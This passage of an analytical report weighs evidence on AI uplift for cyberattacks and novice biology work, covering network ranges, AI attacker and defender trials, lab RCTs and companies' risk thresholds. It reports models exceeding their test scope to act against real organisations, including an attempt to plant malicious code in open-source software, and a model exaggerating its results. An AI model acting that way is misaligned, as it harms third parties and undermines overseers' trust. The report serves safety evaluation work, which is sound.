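A mistake in the test's set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they effectively began with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they could break in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which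 Thesis9 notes gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the public from using these models for hacking. This was the right way to measure what the models can do, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with them.

### Alarms and defenders

The Last Ones has no defenders, few of the usual defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model can try a hundred passwords in a row with no consequence beyond the tokens it uses. Zero Energy has automatic security controls, but nobody was watching them or responding.

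The effect of detection could be large. If each step had a 5 percent chance of alerting a team that then threw the intruder out, a model that always completes all 32 steps on an unwatched network would finish only 19 percent of the time. At 2 percent per step, it would finish 52 percent of the time. Nobody has published the real chance of detection per step for any of these models, and it would depend on the team as much as on the model. For example, a team that leaves at six might not see alerts from a five-hour overnight attack until the next morning, after the attack has ended.

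Some researchers have added AI defenders. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker in 20 experiments on two networks, one modelled on a business and the other on a military organisation. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one specialised for security. It had 30 minutes to strengthen the network before the attack began, and then both worked at the same time for about five and a half hours.

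The attacker won all ten experiments on the business network, taking over 2 to 12 machines each time. In eight of them, it used the defender's own management software to control the machines. The attacker won none of the experiments on the military network. The outcome did not depend on which model defended or which group of real hackers the attacker was imitating.

The experiments don't show whether the attackers were stopped by the defender or by the way the network was built. In earlier work by the same team, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military network of this kind, and 4 hours for a business one. The five and a half hours in these experiments might therefore not have been enough even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans well before the end. That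 is a fair point, but an attacker that seems stuck at hour five may still make progress at hour thirty. Running the same five and a half hours without a defender would have shown whether the defender made the difference.

Their earlier experiments did make that comparison, and adding a defending agent cut the attackers' success by between 0 and 55 percent. That range is too wide for an analyst to use in a calculation. Several team members work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agents and supplies the smaller defending model to customers, so they have an interest in showing that such agents are powerful. All the attacks also came from a model two months older than Mythos Preview.

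### The software around the model

A test of a model on its own can understate what an attacker could do with it, because attackers can combine it with other software. Two studies from 2026 illustrate this, although in both studies something besides the added software also changed.

RAND, an American research organisation, first ran an experiment with human participants, who ranged from novices to technical people with some security background. They had eight hours and could use the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots produced no statistically significant improvement in their performance, and participants almost never solved the harder tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when RAND gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands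 and act on the results. Given simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, the models solved every task, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

The title slightly overstates what the experiment showed. RAND's researchers typed in the instructions themselves and stepped in when a process froze, rather than testing a new group of novices. It is reasonable to infer that a novice who can install the program could do the same, though Sperisen and colleagues concede that some people would still find that daunting. They also changed the model and the software together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, which did not test joining steps together. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders.

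In one of their observations, a model found traces that a different model had left in a system during an earlier attempt, and used them to save time and money. A half-finished attack that nobody has cleaned up may therefore let the next intruder skip the early steps of a chain, though analysts usually picture one attacker who starts from nothing.

The consulting firm Booz Allen varied the supporting software more deliberately. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how the firm tested 18 American and Chinese models on a company network with intrusion sensors. Each model had to issue commands one at a time, with no supporting software and no hacking tools set up for it. Half the score came from finding flaws in programs and half from progress through the network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first with 80 points and was the only model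 to take over the network without being given a stolen password. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, with 13 points.

Then Booz Allen gave Sonnet 5 a harness, which is software that connects a model to hacking tools, keeps it on task and helps it recover from failures. With the harness, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos. Booz Allen concluded that people should assess the whole system instead of the model.

The result is good evidence that a low score without a harness does not show that a model is safe. It doesn't show that the models are equally capable, because Mythos earned its 80 points without a harness and might do better with one. The firm had not tried its harnesses on the Chinese or open-weight models, though it thought that dangerous combinations probably already existed. AISI's single-skill tests have the same bias to some extent, because they use only simple supporting software, which AISI says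 understates what the models can do.

Booz Allen also found a bias in the other direction. Nearly every model could find a flaw that the testers had planted, but all nine of the leading models that tried to find a real flaw in a large, widely used piece of software scored zero, although the report also credits Mythos with understanding that flaw well enough to exploit it. Planted flaws are evidently easier to find than real ones. GPT-6 Astra was not among the 18 models tested, but Irregular's results suggest that it has narrowed this gap. On real software and hardware with nothing planted, it succeeded on 63 percent of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 39 percent of the hard ones, and none in the top category.

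Booz Allen published the ranking together with a tool it is selling to disrupt AI attackers, and said that its methods cut the attackers' success by more than 95 percent in its own tests. Balassone and colleagues' best figure for a defending agent was 55 percent. The two tests differ too much for either number to refute the other, but a buyer should ask what the attackers were and how hard they tried.

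### Break-ins at real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations. It said that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, that people stepped in at a few decision points in each operation, and that a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

Many security specialists were unconvinced. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same intruders, so outsiders could not verify its account. Critics also pointed out that the attackers mostly used ordinary, freely available tools, and doubted that the model had worked with so little help. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, which gave the critics some support.

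The percentage is hard to interpret in any case. If a model does nine tenths of the typing but a person makes the four or five decisions on which the operation depends, the person may be the hardest to replace. The report was decent evidence that spies had used a model against real targets, but weak evidence that the model could have carried out the operation without them.

During security tests in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems that belonged to other people, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In a September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic explained that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Nobody had chosen the victims or was guiding the attacks, and the companies had good reason not to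 exaggerate. In July, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Booz Allen's report treated this as the first time a model had completed the kill chain outside a laboratory.

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI found that in 10 of the runs an agent went beyond the challenge and acted against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to plant malicious code in open-source software. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that all the attempts were unsuccessful and that no harm was known to have resulted. AISI stopped its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous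 capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

These accidents show that a model can get all the way into a real organisation with nobody steering it, but not that it can get into a careful one. Martin reports that in most of the cases at the four companies, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. The successes also came from a larger number of tries, including the failed attempts at AISI, and nobody has published the complete count needed to work out a success rate.

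Deliberate attacks seem to have followed a similar pattern. Martin found that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen such a rise. Attackers were combining cheap or open-weight models with harnesses that security professionals had built for testing. They reportedly used one such harness in a cyberattack on the European Commission. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker would lack. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. So far, the recorded harm comes from more attempts at familiar attack chains, and the main victims are organisations that neglect basic security.

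That list of victims may not mean that well-defended companies are safe. Criminals prefer easy targets, so they might leave a well-defended company alone even if their tools could break into it. The most capable models are also the most tightly restricted by their makers. And an intruder who beat a good security team would be hard to spot, just as the makers of Flame went unnoticed for more than two years.

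The laboratory tests on well-defended targets have different gaps. Zero Energy was a hardened network with a very capable attacker but no active defenders. In *Synthetic APTs* the networks were actively defended, but only by software, and the attacker was a much weaker model. None of these tests put a model like GPT-6.2 Astra outside a hardened network, with no foothold and an experienced human team defending it. In April AISI said that it would build ranges with live monitoring and incident response. Until AISI or another group publishes results from such a range, any estimate of the chance that such an attack would go unnoticed is a guess.

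## Does AI help with separate laboratory tasks add up to help with the whole?

Researchers can repeatedly test a model's attacks on a simulated company network without hurting anyone, but they can't test end to end whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, because doing so would create the danger they are trying to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that testing is often prohibited for this reason, and that much of the key evidence about attackers and their technical difficulties is confidential. Analysts have to rely instead on written questions, planning exercises and supervised laboratory work on harmless material.

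### Written questions

Question-and-answer benchmarks are the easiest evidence to collect, and models do very well on them. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the AI evaluation group METR (2026). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that earlier models had theoretical knowledge but the new ones were getting "a concerning amount of practical knowledge".

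A high score on such a test is good evidence that the model knows the answers. But the question's writer had already noticed that something was wrong, described it in technical language and made sure there was a right answer. A beginner in a laboratory may do none of this, and may not recognise a wrong answer.

Some researchers have therefore given the questions to beginners assisted by a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered a little over 17 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for novices with only the internet. The paper describes the first group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The percentages differ by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect. Scale Labs, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers,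 adds that the assisted novices beat trained experts on several benchmarks, though all of the work took place on a computer.

Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to ordinary laboratory work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 real decisions from the records of harmless research projects, gave AI agents the information the laboratory had at the time, and asked what it should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, so a direct test of that knowledge would have missed the problem. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a benchmark with 100 routine tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* acknowledges that tests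 based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

### Written plans

A planning exercise covers a whole project, but only on paper. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical attack, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who could use Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. A similarly designed experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models.

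If AI help removes four of a plan's six critical failures, the plan's score rises a good deal, but the plan still fails. Anthropic later ran a trial with biologists who had doctorates, and reported in 2026 that they scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best of their plans was not fully workable. The graders also had to predict from the written plans what would go wrong in practice. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

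### The Active Site trial

Laboratory trials also test hands-on skill, but those published before 2026 were very small. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and found no sign that AI helped, though everyone did surprisingly well at some fairly basic tasks. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Its paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), argues that untrained people usually lack skill rather than knowledge.

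Active Site, a research non-profit, then ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, about four fifths of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

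From late June to late August 2025, the participants worked on five harmless tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions and no help from staff. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

The trial's preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks. Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group.

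| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Core task B | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Extra task | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| *All three core tasks* | *5.2%* | *6.6%* | *0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)* |

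A difference of one person is no evidence that AI hinders people. The result is compatible with AI users finishing the core tasks at anywhere from a quarter to more than two and a half times the other group's rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is decent evidence against the very large effect that many people expected, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

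The AI group did better on four of the five single tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Core task A came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the AI group completed it, compared with 62.5 percent of the others, and that difference is significant on its own. But the researchers made about a dozen comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so one positive result is weak evidence. The AI group also completed task A about six days sooner on average, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate points the researchers recorded.

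Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Participants who used the models more did no better on task A than those who used them less.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded part of the trial, and AI companies have an interest in a reassuring result. Registering the main measure in advance and hiding group assignments from the assessors are good protections against bias. The age of the models is a bigger problem for anyone using the result now. For most of the trial, the newest models dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end.

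### Multiplying the tasks

The trial is also a rare check on the arithmetic of composition arguments, because the same people attempted every task. If the three core tasks were independent, multiplying their completion rates would give the share of people who completed all three: 2.0 percent of the AI group and 1.2 percent of the internet group. The actual shares were 5.2 and 6.6 percent.

Some of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at task A before trying task C, so the rate for C already accounts for A. Multiplying only the rates for B and C gives 2.8 and 2.2 percent, still well short of the observed rates. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between people, as with the expert attackers in an earlier example who got past every obstacle. Only 14 of the 76 internet users completed task B, but five of the nine who completed task C completed all three tasks.

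Multiplying the single-task success rates also gets the comparison between the groups wrong, because it predicts that the AI group would finish slightly more often, and that group finished slightly less often. Only four people in the AI group finished, against five in the other, so the difference may well be luck. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Neither the trial nor the single-task figures show whether help with single tasks carries over to the whole.

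Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate is 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent chance that the effect is positive. These numbers are more useful than the raw count, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The 1.32 estimate also depends partly on inferring success at the whole from success at the parts. The AI group did worse on the core tasks as a whole, and the estimate is above 1 because the model also uses results from the single tasks, where the group mostly did better.

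Even the participants who completed all three core tasks did not complete a whole project. Active Site's summary describes the measure as "end-to-end", but the researchers never joined the tasks together, partly as a safety precaution. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, and made some tasks easier than they would be in real life. On the five-level scale for attack chains, the successful participants reached only the third level, where someone has shown the steps separately, and they used harmless stand-ins.

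### Tacit knowledge

Much of the argument about these results is about tacit knowledge, skill that written instructions don't convey, such as a baker's sense of when the dough is ready. If laboratory work depends heavily on it, a model that only produces text can't help a beginner much.

In a 2025 paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey argued that current models already lower this barrier. In their view, people can put much of this supposedly unwritten skill into words, and amateurs have managed complicated technical work before. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, makes a related case. They object that "tacit knowledge" covers everything from simple manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, to expert judgement, which takes years. They think that people who rely on the barrier for security treat easy and hard skills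 alike, and that an attacker may not need the hard ones. As evidence that many people can learn the basic skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international biology competition each year.

The distinction is useful, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because nearly all of those graduates and students had teachers. The numbers are evidence that people can learn laboratory skills when somebody shows them how, but the question is how far people can get with nobody there to teach them.

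The Active Site trial has some better evidence for this side. More than half of the internet group completed core task A with no instruction at all, and Hong and colleagues say that this challenges the assumption that its reliance on tacit knowledge would make it difficult. (They call the success rate much higher than anticipated, though their own planning had assumed 53 percent and the result was 55.)

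Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND, later reexamined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for core task B in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at a choice that participants had to make on a computer before starting hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 participants as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had entered the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. The unworkable plans were often the result of wrong advice from the models. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41 percent, compared with the 21 percent implied by the original count.

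This is the best evidence yet that poor manual skill was not the only obstacle. However, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, a success rate of 41 percent. Those 29 may also have been the more capable participants, in which case the others would have succeeded less often even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that 41 percent is an upper estimate. Their counts cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether people with the internet alone made more or fewer mistakes at the same point.

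Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find a larger effect. That seems likely, but the conclusion again relies on inferring better laboratory work from better answers, which failed to predict the result in 2025.

The sceptics' case rests on that failure. Models of the same generation as o3, which had outscored 94 percent of specialists, made no detectable difference to whether beginners completed the core tasks. Before the trial, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had called for analysis of the whole chain, including access to materials, facilities and specialised skills, instead of tests of what models know about biology. Epoch AI, a research organisation, judged that the existing tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs, mainly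 because the tests reveal little either way. It thought the danger was plausible and that physical trials would probably be needed to answer the most sceptical critics.

The weak point in the sceptics' case is the age of its evidence. RAND's finding that chatbots gave hacking novices no significant help was out of date within months. Laboratory work may change more slowly, because someone still has to do it by hand, but a null result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

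### Results that would change minds

A repeat of the Active Site trial with current models would test both positions. If the models' advice was nearly always right and beginners using it still finished at about the same rate as the internet group, people who think the barrier is overrated would have to accept that something other than information was stopping the beginners. If the AI group finished several times as often, sceptics could no longer treat success on separate questions as irrelevant. The result would be more convincing if participants had to carry their own work from one harmless task to the next.

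The repeat would need to be bigger. At the internet group's completion rate of 6.6 percent, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling, by the standard Hong and colleagues used. Easier tasks or more time would reduce that number, because more people would finish.

Nobody appears to have published such a repeat. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, one of the trial's organisers recommends a new round of trials every six months and says the main difficulty is finding people to run them, not money. He also says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. A trial of beginners can't show how much AI would help people who already have expertise, and he wants researchers to start designing studies of that group.

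So far, AI companies have offered more tests on computers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which an outside firm used harmless stand-ins to measure how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. Unlike separate questions, a simulation like this can test whether a model keeps track of a long project, but it leaves out the physical work that the tacit knowledge dispute is about.

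Even if AI greatly improved novices' success in the laboratory, the overall risk would rise by less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

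## How much evidence should be required before acting?

The right amount of evidence depends mainly on the drawbacks of acting and the harm that could come from waiting. Cryptographers will drop a design because of a weakness that no criminal could yet exploit. The US government's list of urgent software flaws includes only those that someone is known to have attacked. Both practices suit the decisions they were made for. AI companies are still working out how much evidence they should require.

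### HAWK and AES

HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for standardization by NIST, the US standards institute, and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that a company researcher, working with Claude Mythos Preview, had found an attack that roughly halved HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

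Halving a key's strength reduces the attacker's work by far more than half. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's published program should recover a HAWK-256 key in under four hours on one large server. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

The evidence about those larger versions is a proof. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that anyone who can solve a standard problem about grids of points in n/2 + 1 dimensions can also recover a HAWK-n key. This is a composition argument, but the proof guarantees that the steps fit together, whereas with the museum's safe and trolley, somebody would have to try it to find out.

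Before July, mathematicians had proved that an attacker who could find a certain symmetry in HAWK's grid would have a faster attack, but they didn't know whether finding one was feasible. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had been working on an attack himself, now thinks only one modest step was missing from the chain, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Another person reached similar results later the same week.

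HAWK's designers also had a proof that forging a signature would require solving a particular puzzle. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that this proof still holds, but the designers had overestimated how hard the puzzle was.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026) puts the gap at about 17 hours and says another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five. The designers had more time than that to consider it, because Anthropic had told them in June. One of them, Léo Ducas, says that HAWK is not completely broken. Longer keys would make it secure again, but too inefficient to compete. Withdrawing it did little harm, since nobody was using it and eight other candidates remained.

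Anthropic announced a second result on the same day, about AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds, and Mythos Preview made the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still infeasible because the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. Anthropic said that no software in use would have to change. Cryptographers therefore don't always act on a theoretical weakness. The attack on HAWK applied to the full scheme and removed its advantage over its rivals, while the attack on AES stops three rounds short of the full cipher, which would be very expensive to replace.

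The HAWK-256 attack, which was demonstrated end to end, was also easier to check than the AES attack. Anyone can pick a random key and see whether the program recovers it. The AES attack is far too large to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month gaining confidence in an idea that the model had produced in a week.

### Lists and scores

A government department with thousands of unpatched flaws can't treat each one as the cryptographers treated HAWK. CISA therefore keeps a catalogue of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited or tried to exploit. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the agency adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number and a clear remedy, and there is reliable evidence that somebody has tried to exploit it in the wild. Failed attempts and attacks on decoys count as evidence, but scanning, security research and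 published proofs of concept don't.

It is sensible to fix flaws that attackers are known to use first, because they use only a few percent of known flaws. But waiting for evidence of use will leave some victims protected too late. CISA's *BOD 22-01* reports that, of the flaws attackers do use, 42 percent are attacked on the day of disclosure and 75 percent within 28 days. Its catalogue of exploited flaws also lists them one at a time, so it gives no warning of a chain whose parts nobody has used yet.

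CISA now relies less on past exploitation. Its June 2026 order to federal agencies (CISA, 2026) makes known exploitation one of four factors, along with whether the system is exposed to the public, how much control a successful attacker would gain, and whether the attacker could automate exploitation. The last factor is partly a judgement about attacks that have not happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must also check whether an intruder has already got in. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

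The same order ended the requirement for agencies to set priorities using CVSS, the standard system for scoring vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the non-profit that manages CVSS, states that the base score measures a flaw's severity and that nobody should use it alone to judge risk.

FIRST tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker could reach. Suppose a flaw makes a web server reveal the administrator's password to a stranger. The analyst counts the loss of the password but not what the stranger might do with it, because nobody has established that the stranger has anywhere to log in. If the flaw instead reveals the password to someone who already has an account on the machine, the analyst counts full control, because that person could log out and log back in as the administrator.

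Analysts can also score a chain, provided they list each flaw and its score. In FIRST's example, one flaw lets an outsider run a program on a computer but do little damage, and another lets an ordinary user of that computer take it over. The chain's score combines the first flaw's ease of access with the second flaw's damage, because the first flaw gives the attacker the access the second requires.

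This method does not lower a chain's score for having more steps. On each measure of difficulty, the analyst uses the value that is easiest for the attacker, so a chain with one very hard step can score as if that step were easy. A score of 9 therefore reflects how bad a successful attack would be, but is almost no help in judging whether anyone could complete one.

A triage method called SSVC keeps evidence of use separate from severity. CERT/CC's *Exploitation* defines three grades:

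- **None:** no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept
- **Public PoC:** a public proof of concept, or a well-known way to exploit flaws of that kind
- **Active:** shared, reliable evidence that real attackers are using the exploit

The grades describe the present and are not forecasts. "None" means that an adequate search found nothing, not that an attack is impossible. In an earlier version, analysts could assign the middle grade based on widespread rumour, or on private evidence that someone vouched for but did not share. The current version allows neither, which keeps out unsupported claims but also means that an attack may not affect the grade if its victims keep quiet about it.

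### Attacking a live bank

European banks can get much stronger evidence by hiring people to attack them. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes how to do this. The testers attack the bank's live systems, and only a small group inside the bank knows about the test, so it also measures whether the defenders notice. EU law requires the most important banks to undergo a test of this general kind at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

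An intelligence company first works out who might attack the bank and how. The testers then spend at least 12 weeks on three or more scenarios, each running from the first break-in to the attacker's final goal. One scenario may use methods that nobody has seen in a real attack but experts expect in future, so the bank can try out an undemonstrated chain. A public authority monitors the test, which has no pass or fail result.

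Testers who get stuck may receive a "leg-up", such as an account on the bank's internal network. The ECB allows this because testers have little time and many legal and ethical limits, while real attackers may have months to prepare and no such limits. The bank still shouldn't give testers the target itself or switch off its security controls.

Leg-ups help testers get more out of an expensive test, but a scenario that needs one is no longer an end-to-end demonstration. If the testers get to the payment system after the bank has given them a password, they have shown that the inner defences failed, but not that an outsider could have got there without that help. The ECB requires a record of every leg-up, so a reader can see which link the bank supplied.

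These tests can crash live systems or expose customers' data, and they cost so much that the ECB doesn't expect banks to repeat them often. They make sense for a large bank, but not for checking a flaw that somebody could fix in an afternoon.

### AI companies' thresholds

The leading AI companies have published frameworks that describe how dangerous a model must be before they add safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the cyberattack thresholds of six companies as of January 2026. The table shortens these thresholds and includes only some of those from Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

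| Company | The threshold in brief | Evidence that might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Success at one major step |
| Anthropic | Greatly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Either a whole attack or strong help with parts of one |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | An estimate of harm as well as ability |
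| Meta ("Cyber 1") | Breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish, automatically | A whole attack |
| Microsoft ("High") | Gives less skilled attackers meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | A trial with people, or success at a step that usually stops them |
| OpenAI ("High") | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Either a whole attack or one major step |

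The same test result could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's. A model that finds serious flaws but fails to navigate a large network might meet Amazon's or OpenAI's threshold and fall short of Meta's "Cyber 1" (though Meta has a separate threshold for finding flaws). The Frontier Model Forum recommends judging several kinds of evidence together, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough. The companies also haven't agreed on what counts as "significant" help or a well-protected target.

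The frameworks change quickly too. The forum's table uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a substantially different version that Anthropic published eleven days after the forum's report came out. The original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. The newest version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a table of thresholds and safeguards among its recommendations for the whole industry.

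OpenAI has a higher threshold, "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached this level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were at "High". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

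The company then tightened its internal controls and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) names the model as Astra and reports that the changes were also a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a different unreleased model. OpenAI was therefore responding to a real incident as well as an uncertain test result.

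CISA and OpenAI place the burden of proof on opposite sides. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only after somebody has evidence of an attack, while OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against help with biological weapons, without having established that the model needed them.

Acting on "cannot rule out" is reasonable when a missed danger would be much worse than an unnecessary safeguard. But the phrase can describe either a model that did alarmingly well or a test too weak to give an answer, and outsiders need to know which. The company also decides for itself when it has ruled something out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework leaves it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. It also notes that a model might give human attackers a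 great deal of help before it could automate anything, and that a threshold based on automation would miss this.

Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write scenarios of how severe harm could come about, estimate its likelihood and severity, and continue only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a margin for what their tests may have missed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same stages, with risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Writing a scenario makes the company consider the whole chain, including the parts that don't involve AI. But the scenario is still hypothetical, and the company can give its estimate in words instead of numbers.

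### The cost rule

If an action removes a risk completely, it pays when the probability of the loss times its size is greater than the cost of acting. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of $100 million:

| Action | Cost | Pays if the probability is above | If it removes only half the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a fix | $50,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Add monitoring | $5 million | 5% | 10% |
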